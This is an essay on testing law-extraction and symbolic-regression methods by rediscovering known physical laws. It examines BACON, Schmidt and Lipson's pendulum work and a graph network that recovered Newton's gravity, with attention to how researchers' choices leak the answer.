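# Rediscovering Known Physical Laws as a Test of Law Extraction from Neural Networks

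## Testing a method on laws already known

A known-answer test runs a discovery method on a system whose law physicists have already established, to see whether the method finds that law. People who build software for finding laws rely on these tests because they have no other correct answers to compare its results with. The software may work directly on measurements or on a neural network trained on them. Law extraction means obtaining a human-readable law or quantity from such a network, using its internals or its predictions. The usual test systems are textbook examples, such as planets under gravity, pendulums that conserve energy, and magnets that lose their magnetization when heated.

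What researchers want from the test, though, is confidence about systems where nobody has the key. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on 30 years of solar-system orbits, got Newton's law of gravitation out of it, and wrote that "our result serves as a validation that our method can discover unknown laws". Set out as an argument, that runs:

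1. The method returned Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data.
2. Newton's law is the correct law for those data.
3. Whatever made the method succeed there will also be present when the law is unknown.
4. Therefore the method can discover unknown laws.

Anyone can check that the method produced a formula and that the formula is Newton's. The argument in the quoted sentence depends mainly on an unstated premise about why the method succeeded. Lemos and colleagues give a reason to question that premise. Near the end of the paper, they write that the recovery was possible only because they had built in some physics, particularly Newton's second and third laws of motion and spherical symmetry. They also describe their purpose more modestly there, as confirming that *known* laws are discoverable with their method.

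Answer leakage occurs when a choice of variables, units, architecture, data or stopping rule supplies part of the law under test. Some leakage is unavoidable because, as the same paper points out, nobody discovers a theory without assuming something, if only the concepts of space and time. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the answer leaked into a test, and whether the same help would be available for a law that nobody has written down yet.

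Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that if general-purpose networks cannot recover the simple, known laws of classical mechanics, people are unlikely to trust them with unknown ones. Doubting a method because it fails on known laws seems safer than trusting one because it succeeds, provided the failure isn't specific to one set-up.

### Networks, probes and formulas

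A neural network is a function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using examples, until the network's outputs come close to the right ones. A network trained on orbits, for example, can take in a planet's past positions and output the next one. Between input and output it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called internal activations, and people look for physics in these. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer (the network design behind language models) on orbits. It has 109 million weights and represents each item of its input as a list of 768 numbers, none of them labeled as a distance or a speed.

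A probe is a simple model, often linear, that someone trains to read a chosen quantity from those activations. To look for a planet's distance from the Sun, a linear probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a coefficient and adds up the results, with coefficients that bring the sum as near as possible to the true distance over many examples. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average),

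so that 1 means a perfect reading and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A high R² can be cheap. Liu and colleagues note that a probe with more coefficients than examples could fit even random numbers; in their analysis of the transformer's input layer they had 7,000 examples to 768 coefficients, which avoids the problem.

Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical expression that fits given data. Given distances 1, 2 and 3 with forces 12, 3 and 1.33, it should return 12/r². Formulas are discrete, so the program cannot improve one gradually, as training does with a network's weights. It has to try candidates, and M symbols make M^L strings of length L, which is a trillion strings for ten symbols and length twelve. Search programs therefore reward brevity as well as accuracy.

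That preference for brevity is an example of inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour certain kinds of function when the data fit several. Infinitely many wiggly curves pass through three points on a straight line, so a method that returns the line has a bias toward lines. Every method has some such bias. Vafa and colleagues start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which loosely states that no learning method beats any other on average if any function at all could have generated the data. A method that does well on physics problems does so because its biases suit physics, either by chance or by design.

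Three terms come from physics. The state of a system is the set of variables that determine its future under a given theory; for a planet and the Sun under Newton's theory, these are the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses. A conserved quantity is a function of the state that stays constant along each trajectory. As a frictionless pendulum swings, its height and speed change, but its energy, ½mv² + mgh, stays the same. An order parameter is zero in one phase of matter and non-zero in another. In a small region of cold iron, the atoms' magnetic moments mostly point the same way, so the region has a net magnetization. Above about 770 °C, they point in all directions and their average is zero. Finding a conserved quantity or an order parameter in a network also counts as law extraction, although neither is an equation of motion.

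### Two correct descriptions of an orbit

Gravity makes a good test case partly because the history of physics contains two correct descriptions of the same orbits. Johannes Kepler published his in the early seventeenth century, using only geometry and timing, without masses or forces. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of the orbital period T is proportional to the cube of R, half the length of the ellipse's long axis. With T in years and R in Earth–Sun distances, this third law is T² = R³. Kepler's own figures for Mars were R = 1.524 and T = 1.881 (686.95 days), which make both sides 3.54.

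Isaac Newton's *Principia* of 1687 describes the same motion through a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A second rule, F = ma, turns the force into an acceleration a. For a planet of mass m and a Sun of mass M, the planet's mass appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a = GM/r². (One consequence is that the orbit of a light planet gives no clue to the planet's own mass, and so none to the size of the force on it.)

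For a circular orbit, Kepler's third law follows from Newton's law of gravitation in one line of algebra. A body moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates toward the centre at 4π²r/T². Setting this equal to GM/r², where M is the mass of the central body, gives T² = (4π²/GM) r³. The inverse-square law can also be derived from the third law, and according to Nave, in *Kepler's Laws*, that is how Newton first formulated the law of gravitation. Nave adds that this form of the third law is an approximation, which is good for planets because the Sun is so much more massive than they are. The exact version replaces M with M + m, where m is the mass of the orbiting body.

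Elliptical orbits take more work. Hall and Higson (1998), in *Paths of the Planets*, give a proof that uses only plane geometry, based on a lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. They divide the orbit into slices that each span the same small angle as seen from the Sun. The area of a slice is proportional to r², where r is the planet's distance from the Sun. Because the pull is directed at the Sun, the planet sweeps out area at a steady rate, so the time it spends in a slice is also proportional to r². The pull is proportional to 1/r². The change in velocity across a slice is the pull multiplied by the time, so r² cancels. The velocity therefore changes by the same amount in every slice, and the direction of the change turns by the same angle from one slice to the next. If all the velocity arrows are drawn from one point, their tips form a regular polygon for a closed orbit, and the polygon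 becomes a circle as the slices shrink. From that circle Hall and Higson construct an ellipse whose tangent matches the direction of the planet's motion at every angle. Two curves that share a tangent direction at every angle have the same shape, so the orbit is an ellipse.

A network could therefore predict the next position in either of two ways, and Liu and colleagues name them after the two men. A Keplerian network fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continues the curve. A Newtonian one works out the force from the most recent positions and takes a small step forward:

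next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a × (time step)².

Newton's equations and a fitted ellipse both predict ordinary orbits correctly. Their predictions differ when something changes that the ellipse doesn't encode. Suppose the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. Newton's equations predict that a planet on a circular orbit would then be moving at exactly escape speed and would leave on a parabola. An ellipse fitted to the planet's past positions would still predict the old orbit.

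### Four meanings of "recovering a law"

Since two such different procedures can give the same forecast, it matters what researchers mean when they say that a network or a method has recovered a law. They could mean at least four things.

Accurate prediction is the weakest evidence that a network has learned the known law. Vafa and colleagues' transformer scored an R² above 0.9999 on held-out orbits, but Kepler's ellipses would score about as well, so the score doesn't show whether the network contains anything like a force. Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for what they want from a world model.

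A network might also be said to have the law if a probe can read the relevant quantity, such as the force, from its activations. This seems much closer to having the law, but the network may not use a quantity that a probe can decode. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several different sets of variables are all predictable from the activations, a probe cannot show which of them the network relies on. This is a particular problem for orbits, because Kepler's quantities and Newton's describe the same motion. Around a Sun of fixed mass, the planet's position alone determines its acceleration, so a probe may read the force fairly well even from a network that only continues ellipses. Probing also requires someone to choose the target beforehand, as Liu and colleagues concede. That is easy when the law is already known, but it is most of the problem when the law is unknown.

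A more demanding standard is whether a model uses what it has learned on new tasks, whatever its activations contain. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues, which despite its name does not probe activations, fine-tunes a model (trains the finished model a little further) on many small datasets. The outputs in each dataset depend only on a stated set of underlying variables, such as Newton's state. The probe then tests whether the model extrapolates according to those variables. In a related experiment, they gave their transformer 1% of the true forces on the planets of the solar system and looked at the forces it predicted for the rest of each orbit. A model that works from masses and distances should need few examples for this, while one that continues ellipses has no special advantage. To use the probe, the analyst still has to say which variables to test for.

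Finally, a method may produce an explicit equation, such as F = G m₁m₂/r². A physicist can challenge an equation, combine it with others, and apply it far outside the original data. Lemos and colleagues note that their formula can model the dynamics of a galaxy, while the network it came from is accurate only on inputs similar to its training data. Good probe scores don't provide such an equation. Liu and colleagues call what their probes found "implicit knowledge" and say that extracting equations would require a further mechanism, such as symbolic regression.

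Recovering the equation does not imply the other results. Symbolic regression can return Newton's law from a table of masses, distances and forces without a network, in which case the equation is evidence about the table and the search. Even when a network is involved, a search that favours short formulas may turn a rough approximation into an exact law, so the equation alone doesn't prove that the network represented the law in that form.

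### Three questions for one test

A known-answer test can check whether the network encodes the law or whether the extraction method works, and the two are easy to confuse. A working method should extract the law if the network encodes it and return nothing if the network does not.

In terms borrowed from medical testing, a method's sensitivity is how often it reports a law that is present, and its specificity is how often it reports none when none is present. Measuring them requires a set of cases in which the experimenter knows independently whether the law is present. One run on one trained network isn't enough. If Newton's formula doesn't appear, the network may never have learned it, or the method may have missed it. If the formula does appear, it may have come from the network, or the experimenter's choices may have leaked it.

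When a search fails to recover a known law, an oracle can help show whether the search or the network is at fault. An oracle is a comparison model that receives the true state, and it shows whether the test can be passed at all. Vafa and colleagues ran symbolic regression on an oracle's force predictions and obtained Newton's law. The same kind of search on their transformer's predictions did not produce it. Since the search could find the law when the predictions contained it, the transformer is the more likely cause of the failure.

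The search still returned formulas when applied to the transformer. For one sample of simulated solar systems, it gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), a law of gravity that does not depend on distance. The search ranks its candidates and outputs the best one, so it returns a formula whether or not there is a law to find. Anyone who knows Newton's law can reject this formula immediately, but someone working on an unknown law would need other grounds. There was at least one here, since five samples gave five different formulas and a law of gravity should not depend on the sample. The experiment by Lemos and colleagues did not test a case where the right output was "no law", because it used one real system, which Newton's law describes very well.

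## Equation searches on chosen variables: BACON and Eureqa

The earliest known-answer tests of this kind used no neural networks. A researcher gave a program a table of numbers from a textbook system, and the program searched for a formula that fitted them. Without a trained network in between, it is fairly easy to tell what the researcher contributed and what the program contributed.

### BACON's three rules

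The best-known early program is BACON, which Pat Langley wrote at Carnegie Mellon University. *BACON* (Langley, 1977) describes a test of the program in an artificial two-dimensional world whose objects had attributes such as position, colour and velocity. The programmer chose the attributes and wrote the law that the objects obeyed, and BACON had to find that law from the numbers. Over the next decade, Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow developed several numbered versions of the program and applied them to laws from the history of physics and chemistry.

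Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe how the fourth version, BACON.4, relates two columns of numbers. The rules amount to this:

- If the two columns rise together, add a column containing their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, add a column containing their product.
- If a column stays constant, report it as a law.

BACON treats each new column like the original ones, so it can build complicated expressions out of simple steps. Kepler's third law takes three steps. In the table below, D is a planet's average distance from the Sun, measured in Earth–Sun distances, and P is its period in years.

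| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program forms D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D/P falls as D²/P rises, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P², which is the same for all four planets to within about a third of one percent.

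"Constant" therefore has to mean constant within some tolerance. Langley admitted that the 1977 program could not handle noise at all. Later versions had an adjustable error margin, and their developers said that a generous margin would make the program accept the wrong laws that scientists had once accepted. The choice of margin can thus affect which law the program finds.

BACON's search is small. Ratios and products of two columns give only power laws, of the form DᵃPᵇ = constant. If the exponents are integers from −3 to 3, there are just sixteen distinct laws, counting "D is constant" and "P is constant". A person with a calculator could try them all in an afternoon. BACON's success with Kepler's law is therefore little evidence of how hard searching is, and most of the debate about the program has concerned its data.

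### What BACON's authors claimed, and what they fed it

Langley and Zytkow credit BACON.4 with rediscovering forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Snell's law of refraction and Black's law of specific heat, among others. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1981), in *BACON.5*, concluded that the program's rules "appear to be general mechanisms applicable to discovery in diverse domains". In their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*, Langley, Simon, Bradshaw and Zytkow went further, claiming that they were explaining how the historical discoverers had worked and that their programs' processes "actually make scientific discoveries".

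Historians can argue about whether Kepler thought like BACON. The claim that matters for known-answer tests is that the program makes discoveries, and here the details of the data are awkward. Albrecht Heeffer of Ghent University went back to the inputs. As Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, recounts, the earliest version to "discover" Kepler's third law worked on three invented planets with distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27. The authors said openly that they had contrived these numbers to fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that a quadratic fits them exactly too:

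P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10.

BACON did not return this quadratic because its rules could not build it. Three points are not enough to choose between a quadratic and a power law, so the result depended on the program's inductive bias. Data from real planets would have ruled out the quadratic. It gives Jupiter a period of 11.73 years, which is only about 1% off, but it gives Mercury a period of minus 0.02 years. Adding one real planet such as Mercury to the data would have made this rigged demonstration a modest test.

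The refraction example is worse. Snell's law states that when light passes from one material to another, the sine of the incoming angle divided by the sine of the refracted angle is constant. BACON.4 received a table of sines, so it did not have to discover that the law involves sines, which is the hardest part. Three of the sines in the table, as Heeffer reproduces it, are greater than 1, which is impossible, so nobody can have measured them. Somebody must have computed the table from the law, and inverted the law in doing so, since Heeffer notes that the ratio for water is the inverse of the correct one.

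Real historical data would have led the program to a different formula. Ptolemy's figures, from the second century, were the standard for hundreds of years. For light entering water at 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°, he gave refracted angles of 8.0°, 15.5°, 22.5° and 29.0°. The increments shrink by exactly half a degree each time, and the whole table fits (33n − n²)/4, where n is the incoming angle divided by ten. Heeffer thinks Ptolemy built his table this way because ancient astronomers customarily did. A good formula search would find this quadratic, which fits the table but does not correctly describe how light refracts.

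Later versions did use realistic planetary figures. BACON.3 received distances D for the six planets known to Kepler and a "slope" s for each, which works out as the number of degrees the planet travels around the Sun per day (4.091 for Mercury, 0.986 for the Earth). The program found that D³s² is constant at about 0.97. Heeffer complains that the Earth's value should be 0.986, but he labels the column D³s in his table. The square of 0.986 is 0.972, so the program's result is correct. The slope contains the period, since s = 360/P with P in days, but not the exponents, so the program did find those from this input.

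### Whether choosing the columns was the hard part

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that BACON's developers had done the difficult work before the program started, by choosing its data. BACON received two columns of numbers, both relevant, while Kepler had to find the relevant quantities in a great mass of astronomical material.

This objection combines two kinds of help that differ greatly in importance. One is leaving out irrelevant columns. That saves a computer very little work, because twenty columns make 190 pairs, and testing sixteen power laws on each pair takes only about 3,000 checks. Keeping the irrelevant columns does raise the risk of coincidence, since there are only six planets and one of thousands of candidates may fit by luck. Astronomers have already met such a coincidence in the Titius–Bode rule, an eighteenth-century formula that is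 not a physical law. It puts the planets at distances 0.4 + 0.3k, with k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The rule works well as far as Uranus, if one counts the dwarf planet Ceres, but it puts Neptune at 38.8 when the actual distance is about 30.

The other kind of help is supplying a column that nobody could have observed directly. Astronomers see directions in the sky. To work out a planet's distance from the Sun, they need a model in which planets go around the Sun, which somebody first had to devise. BACON.3's slope also requires such a model, because it comes from the angle between the planet and a fixed star as seen from the Sun, where nobody has taken measurements. Multiplying and dividing raw sky positions would not produce these columns.

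The closest BACON's proponents came to an answer was an experiment that Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon had already published. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), they gave fourteen people the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers were, and asked for a law that summarized them. Four found that the period varies as the 3/2 power of the distance, and a fifth came close. In a 1989 report on the experiment, under the same title, Qin and Simon add that the subjects searched in ways similar to BACON's.

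So people can find Kepler's law from two unlabelled columns without using any astronomy, though ten of the fourteen subjects failed. But the subjects received the same two columns as BACON, so the experiment can't show that choosing them was easy. If anything, it supports the critics. According to Heeffer, Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618, and even then he miscalculated and rejected it for two months. He had long been trying to match the orbits to Platonic solids and musical intervals. As early as 1599 he computed orbital radii from musical proportions and got 4.745 for Jupiter, where the observed figure was above 5.2. Qin and Simon's instructions told their subjects that one column depended on the other by some numerical rule, and that was most of what Kepler lacked.

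### Schmidt and Lipson's score for non-trivial laws

Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University applied a much larger search to harder systems. Their program later became the commercial product Eureqa. *SynPAT* (2025), a paper on generating artificial theories to test such software, lists Eureqa as part of the DataRobot suite. Other researchers have since used it as a baseline for comparison on textbook equations.

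BACON reported a law whenever a column stayed constant. That stops working once a program can use sines, cosines and arbitrary numbers, because there are infinitely many ways to write a constant. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, give the example of sin²x + cos²x, which equals 1 regardless of the system. Other expressions, such as 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²), vary so little that noise in the data would hide the variation.

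Their solution was to require a candidate formula to predict how one variable changes relative to another. A pendulum one metre long shows how this works. Let θ be its angle and ω its angular velocity. If a function f(θ, ω) stays constant during the swing, any effect of a small change in θ must cancel the effect of the accompanying change in ω, and calculus then gives

dθ/dω = −(∂f/∂ω) / (∂f/∂θ),

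where ∂f/∂ω is the rate at which f changes with ω alone. The right-hand side comes from the formula and the left-hand side from the data, so the program can compare them at every recorded moment. The score is the negative average of log(1 + |difference|), and a perfect formula scores 0.

The pendulum's energy is proportional to ω² − 19.6 cos θ. This formula predicts a ratio of −2ω/(19.6 sin θ), or −ω/(9.8 sin θ). In the data, θ changes at the rate ω and ω changes at the rate −9.8 sin θ, so the measured ratio of the two rates is the same. The trivial candidate sin²θ + cos²θ gives 0/0, so it makes no prediction. The candidate 4.56 + 1/(100 + θ²) doesn't contain ω, so it predicts a ratio of 0 throughout, which doesn't match the data.

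The search uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts with random formulas, keeps those that score better, and makes new ones by splicing two formulas together or changing a symbol. Schmidt and Lipson's *Supporting Online Material* (2009) traces one lineage from the random string x + x − c − y, through many mutations, to the equation of an ellipse. The search kept 2,048 formulas at a time, spread over 32 processor cores. Each formula could have up to 128 operations, drawn from addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine. Schmidt and Lipson estimated that there were roughly 10¹⁰⁸ possible formulas, too many to check one by one.

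### What the pendulum runs returned

Schmidt and Lipson filmed sliding carts joined by springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which moves chaotically at high energy. The program received angles or positions and, in some runs, velocities and accelerations calculated from them.

The variables supplied largely determined the kind of law the program found. Given only the pendulum's position, it returned the equation of a circle. Given velocities as well, it returned energy laws, and given accelerations, it returned the equation of motion. Schmidt and Lipson acknowledge that choosing the variables lets the user control, "to an extent", what type of law the program finds. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they credit the program with finding these laws without any prior knowledge of physics, kinematics or geometry. They also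 converted the camera's marker positions into the angles of the two arms beforehand. However, someone who didn't know the law would probably still think of measuring the angles of two hinged rods, so supplying them is much less help than supplying a planet's distance from the Sun.

For a double pendulum with equal arms and equal weights, the energy law is

ω₁² + 0.5ω₂² + ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − 19.6 cos θ₁ − 9.8 cos θ₂.

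The program took 30 to 40 hours to find the form of this expression in noisy film data. The result also depended on which swings were in the data. The program returned conservation of angular momentum when it was given only fast, chaotic motion. That law is nearly true when the arms move so fast that gravity hardly matters. Slow swings alone produced approximations valid for small angles. The program found the exact energy law after Schmidt and Lipson combined the two sets of data.

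They also cut the search to 7 or 8 hours by seeding it with terms from the laws the program had found for the single pendulum and the pair of carts. (They call the speedup nearly an order of magnitude, but it is closer to a factor of five.) Seeding is sensible, and scientists do reuse old terms. But Schmidt and Lipson knew that the double pendulum's energy contains the same sorts of terms as the energies of these simpler systems. For an unknown law, somebody would have to guess which solved problems resemble the unsolved one, and a bad guess could slow the search.

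Other runs are more reassuring. When Schmidt and Lipson removed sine and cosine from the available operations, the program returned ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴ for the single pendulum. The correct expansion of the energy in powers of θ begins ω² + 9.8θ² − 0.82θ⁴, apart from a constant, so the program had found a decent approximation without the cosine in the exact law. They also ran a test that a formula merely tuned to one pendulum would have failed. They simulated 100 double pendulums with random masses and lengths, refitted the energy law to each, and searched for formulas for the coefficients. The search found the correct combinations of masses and lengths, and the only fixed number in them was 19.6, twice the acceleration due to gravity.

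Each run ended with a shortlist of about ten formulas of increasing length, and Schmidt and Lipson chose the final one by hand. Knowing the correct law could easily have influenced their choice, but they also describe a rule that someone studying an unknown system could apply. Accuracy tends to jump at a certain length and then barely improve, and the rule is to choose the formula at the jump. In all their experiments, that formula was an exact law.

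### Whether the score already contained mechanics

The mathematician Christopher Hillar and the neuroscientist Friedrich Sommer disputed the claim that the program knew no physics. Their argument, which Hillar and Sommer (2012) set out in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, starts with a problem in the published formulas. For systems with more than two variables, Schmidt and Lipson's supplement replaces the simple rates of change with ones that allow two variables, x and y, to change together. The predicted ratio then becomes

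(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx).

The numerator is the change in f per unit of y and the denominator is the change in f per unit of x, so the quotient is dx/dy for any f, and every formula would get a perfect score. Schmidt and Lipson's worked example, for the double pendulum's energy, cancels in this way, and they took the agreement as confirmation. Hillar and Sommer also computed the score on the published data for a spring and found it flat, as their proof implies.

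A flat score can't guide a search, so the program must have computed something else. Hillar and Sommer's guess is that it compared (∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x) with the measured ratio, as in the two-variable case, with either a plus or a minus sign between them. Take y to be the velocity of x. With one choice of sign, the condition for a perfect score is

(acceleration) × ∂f/∂y + (velocity) × ∂f/∂x = 0,

which the energy satisfies because of Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of classical mechanics. Any function of the energy, such as its square, satisfies it equally well, so they suspect that the limit on formula length is what made the program return the energy itself.

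With the opposite sign, the search can find a Lagrangian, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy V, but only if the kinetic energy is a sum of terms ½mv², one for each coordinate. The condition then reduces to Newton's second law, m × (acceleration) = −dV/dx. This excludes the double pendulum, whose kinetic energy contains the mixed term ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂). Hillar and Sommer conclude that the score "directly incorporates laws of physics". They suggest explicitly writing Hamilton's equations, or the corresponding equations for Lagrangians, into the score.

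The charge seems right for Lagrangians but overstated for energy. For a single coordinate, the condition above is just the chain rule applied to "f does not change over time", so any conserved quantity satisfies it, in any kind of mechanics. A Lagrangian is not conserved. For the single pendulum it is proportional to ω² + 19.6 cos θ, which rises and falls with every swing, and the program can only favor it if someone flips the sign in the score. Schmidt and Lipson confirm in their supplement that they varied the signs to look for different types of law. Someone who didn't already know that Lagrangians are useful would probably have had no reason to do this.

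Hillar and Sommer's reconstruction of the score does not explain how the program found the double pendulum's energy law. Their condition applies to one coordinate and its velocity at a time. Because of the mixed term, the double pendulum's energy does not satisfy that condition for either arm separately; the contributions cancel only when the two arms are added together. The supplement is consistent with another version, which pairs each angle with its own velocity and then compares the arms. With the sign set for conservation, that version tests whether f stays constant overall, and it assumes no mechanics. The published formulas don't show which version Schmidt and Lipson ran.

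*Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. A genetic programming bibliography lists the comment's first version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and cites a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year.

### What passing these tests is worth

Schmidt and Lipson's results are good evidence that a formula search can work on problems of realistic size. Their search found a five-term law in noisy measurements, among too many candidates to enumerate, and the law is correct regardless of the dispute over the score. This is evidence of sensitivity when the data include the right variables. BACON's Kepler result is much weaker evidence of sensitivity because there were so few formulas to try.

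Neither program's record gives much evidence about specificity. Schmidt and Lipson expected data without a law to produce only long, complicated formulas and no clear jump in accuracy. That is plausible, but every system they list had a law to find. A formula can also look like a law without being one, as the angular-momentum result from the chaotic swings did. A physicist who didn't know the energy law could still have caught that error by testing the formula on slow swings, where gravity matters and angular momentum is plainly not conserved.

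## Newton's gravity from a network built on Newton's mechanics

BACON and Schmidt and Lipson's program searched for formulas directly in a table of data. Lemos and colleagues instead trained a neural network to reproduce the accelerations of bodies in the solar system, then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that plays the role of a force. They used the network because a formula search on the raw data would have taken orders of magnitude longer. They published the work in *Machine Learning: Science and Technology* in 2023, a year after the preprint.

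### How the network computes an acceleration

The data give the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets, and the moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg) every 30 minutes from January 1980 to January 2013. Lemos and colleagues used the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, for training and the last three for validation. They trained the network to predict each body's acceleration, which they calculated from the changes in its velocity.

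They used a graph network, a design that treats objects as points and their interactions as links between the points. Thirty-one bodies make 465 pairs. Every body has one adjustable number attached to it, which stays the same throughout the 30 years. A single small network, shared by all the pairs, takes in the displacement between two bodies and their two adjustable numbers. It outputs three numbers, the components of a force. The rest is fixed arithmetic:

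1. One body in each pair receives this force, and the other receives the same force with the opposite sign.
2. The forces on each body are added up.
3. Dividing a body's total by its adjustable number gives its predicted acceleration.

Step 1 is Newton's third law of motion, and step 3 is his second, F = ma. The adjustable numbers therefore act as masses. The Sun's is fixed at 1, so the other 30 are in units of the Sun's mass, and training fits them along with the network's weights.

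### The equation and the masses

The average error in the accelerations was about 0.2% on the validation years. Lemos and colleagues' formula for this error squares the relative difference, so a typical prediction was off by roughly 4.5%. Orbits computed from the network's accelerations followed the true ones for several months and then drifted away.

For the formula search, they took 500 examples that they had not used in training, each a random pair of bodies at a random time. Their search program, PySR, looked for an expression that reproduced the shared network's force. It tested over a hundred million candidates and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its extra length, which automates Schmidt and Lipson's rule of picking the formula where accuracy jumps. The best score went to

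Fₓ = −G m₁m₂ x / r³,

where x is the displacement along one axis and r is the distance. Since x/r only gives the direction, this is the inverse-square law. The fitted value of G was also close to the accepted one.

This equation predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. That can happen because the network's force scatters around the true one, and a short formula is too simple to reproduce the scatter. The comparison is some of the best evidence in the paper because it requires only the recorded orbits, so someone studying an unknown force could make it too.

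Lemos and colleagues then replaced the shared network with the equation and refitted the masses and G. The average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. They don't specify whether the percentages refer to the masses or to their logarithms, which the network uses and their charts show. The difference could be large, since a 9.1% error in the logarithm of the Earth's mass, in solar units, would be a factor of about three in the mass.

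### Masses that the orbits do not reveal

The errors in the masses varied from body to body. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred from the data only if the body noticeably moves something else. The Earth's mass is easy to find because the Earth pulls on the Moon almost half as strongly as the Sun does. Mercury has no moon, and its pull on Venus is around a millionth of the Sun's. Its clearest effect is on the Sun, but its pull there is only about 3% of Jupiter's, which is less than the network's typical error.

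To check this explanation, Lemos and colleagues added up the gravitational potential that each body produces at all the others and compared this total with the error in the body's estimated mass. Bodies with larger totals tended to have smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.64 on logarithmic scales. The bodies with poorly estimated masses included Mercury, Venus, Mars (whose moons were too small for the data set), and the small moons Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid.

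After the refit, the correlation strengthened to −0.87, as one would expect if the equation had removed the errors caused by the network's rough approximation of the force and left mainly those caused by missing information. These failures don't count against the method, because the orbits barely depend on the masses in question at this level of precision.

### What the researchers supplied

Lemos and colleagues disclose most of what they built in. The table lists their choices and some consequences they do not state.

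| Supplied | What it settled in advance |
|---|---|
| Accelerations as the target, divided by a mass (second law) | Forces change velocities |
| Equal and opposite forces (third law) | The two bodies in a pair feel forces of the same size |
| Forces that act in pairs and add up | A third body cannot alter the pull between two others |
| Displacement as the only input that changes over time | The force does not depend on velocity, on the date or on location in space |
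| Random rotations of the training data | A strong push toward a force with no preferred direction |
| One number per body | The same quantity governs a body's inertia and its pull |
| Logarithms of distance, mass and force | Power laws become straight lines |
| The distance r as an input to the formula search | The search can write Newton's law |

The logarithms help more than one might expect. Lemos and colleagues introduced them because distances and forces in the solar system span many orders of magnitude. But in logarithms, the size of Newton's force is

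log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r,

which is a weighted sum of the network's inputs and about as easy a function as a network can learn. This doesn't reveal that the exponent is 2, since any power law would become equally easy. A force that died away exponentially would have been harder.

The distance r had to be an input because the search could only add, subtract, multiply and divide. Calculating r from the three components of the displacement takes a square root, so without r the search could not have produced Newton's law, however long a formula it was allowed. Supplying r is a fairly mild form of answer leakage, because almost anyone looking for a force between two bodies would try the distance between them, and adding a square root to the allowed operations would also have solved the problem.

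The built-in laws of motion contributed more, because once the accelerations follow an inverse-square law, they leave only one way for the force to depend on the masses. Suppose the data show that body 2 gives body 1 an acceleration of c₂/r², where c₂ depends only on body 2. By the second law, the force on body 1 is m₁c₂/r², and the force on body 2 is m₂c₁/r². The third law makes these equal, so c₁/m₁ = c₂/m₂. This holds for every pair, so c must be the same multiple of the mass for every body. Calling that multiple G gives a force of Gm₁m₂/r².

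The remaining unknowns were how the pull varies with distance, its direction, the value of G and the 30 masses. BACON's method could find the exponent from a column of accelerations. The Earth accelerates toward the Sun at 5.93 mm/s², and Jupiter, 5.203 times as far away, accelerates at 0.219 mm/s². The ratio is 27.1, which is 5.203 squared. Finding the masses was harder, and well beyond what BACON could do, because the network had to separate many simultaneous pulls given only the Sun's mass.

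### The defence that every discovery needs assumptions

Lemos and colleagues anticipate this kind of criticism and answer that every theory rests on assumptions. A specific law, such as Hooke's law for springs, can only be stated within a framework such as classical mechanics. They present their method as a tool that makes parts of a scientist's work more efficient, and say the equations it proposes need further experiments.

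This is a good defence of a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. Newton also had his laws of motion when he worked out gravitation, so looking for a force within known mechanics is a realistic task. Most of the assumptions in the table belong to mechanics in general, so someone studying a new force between particles could make them too.

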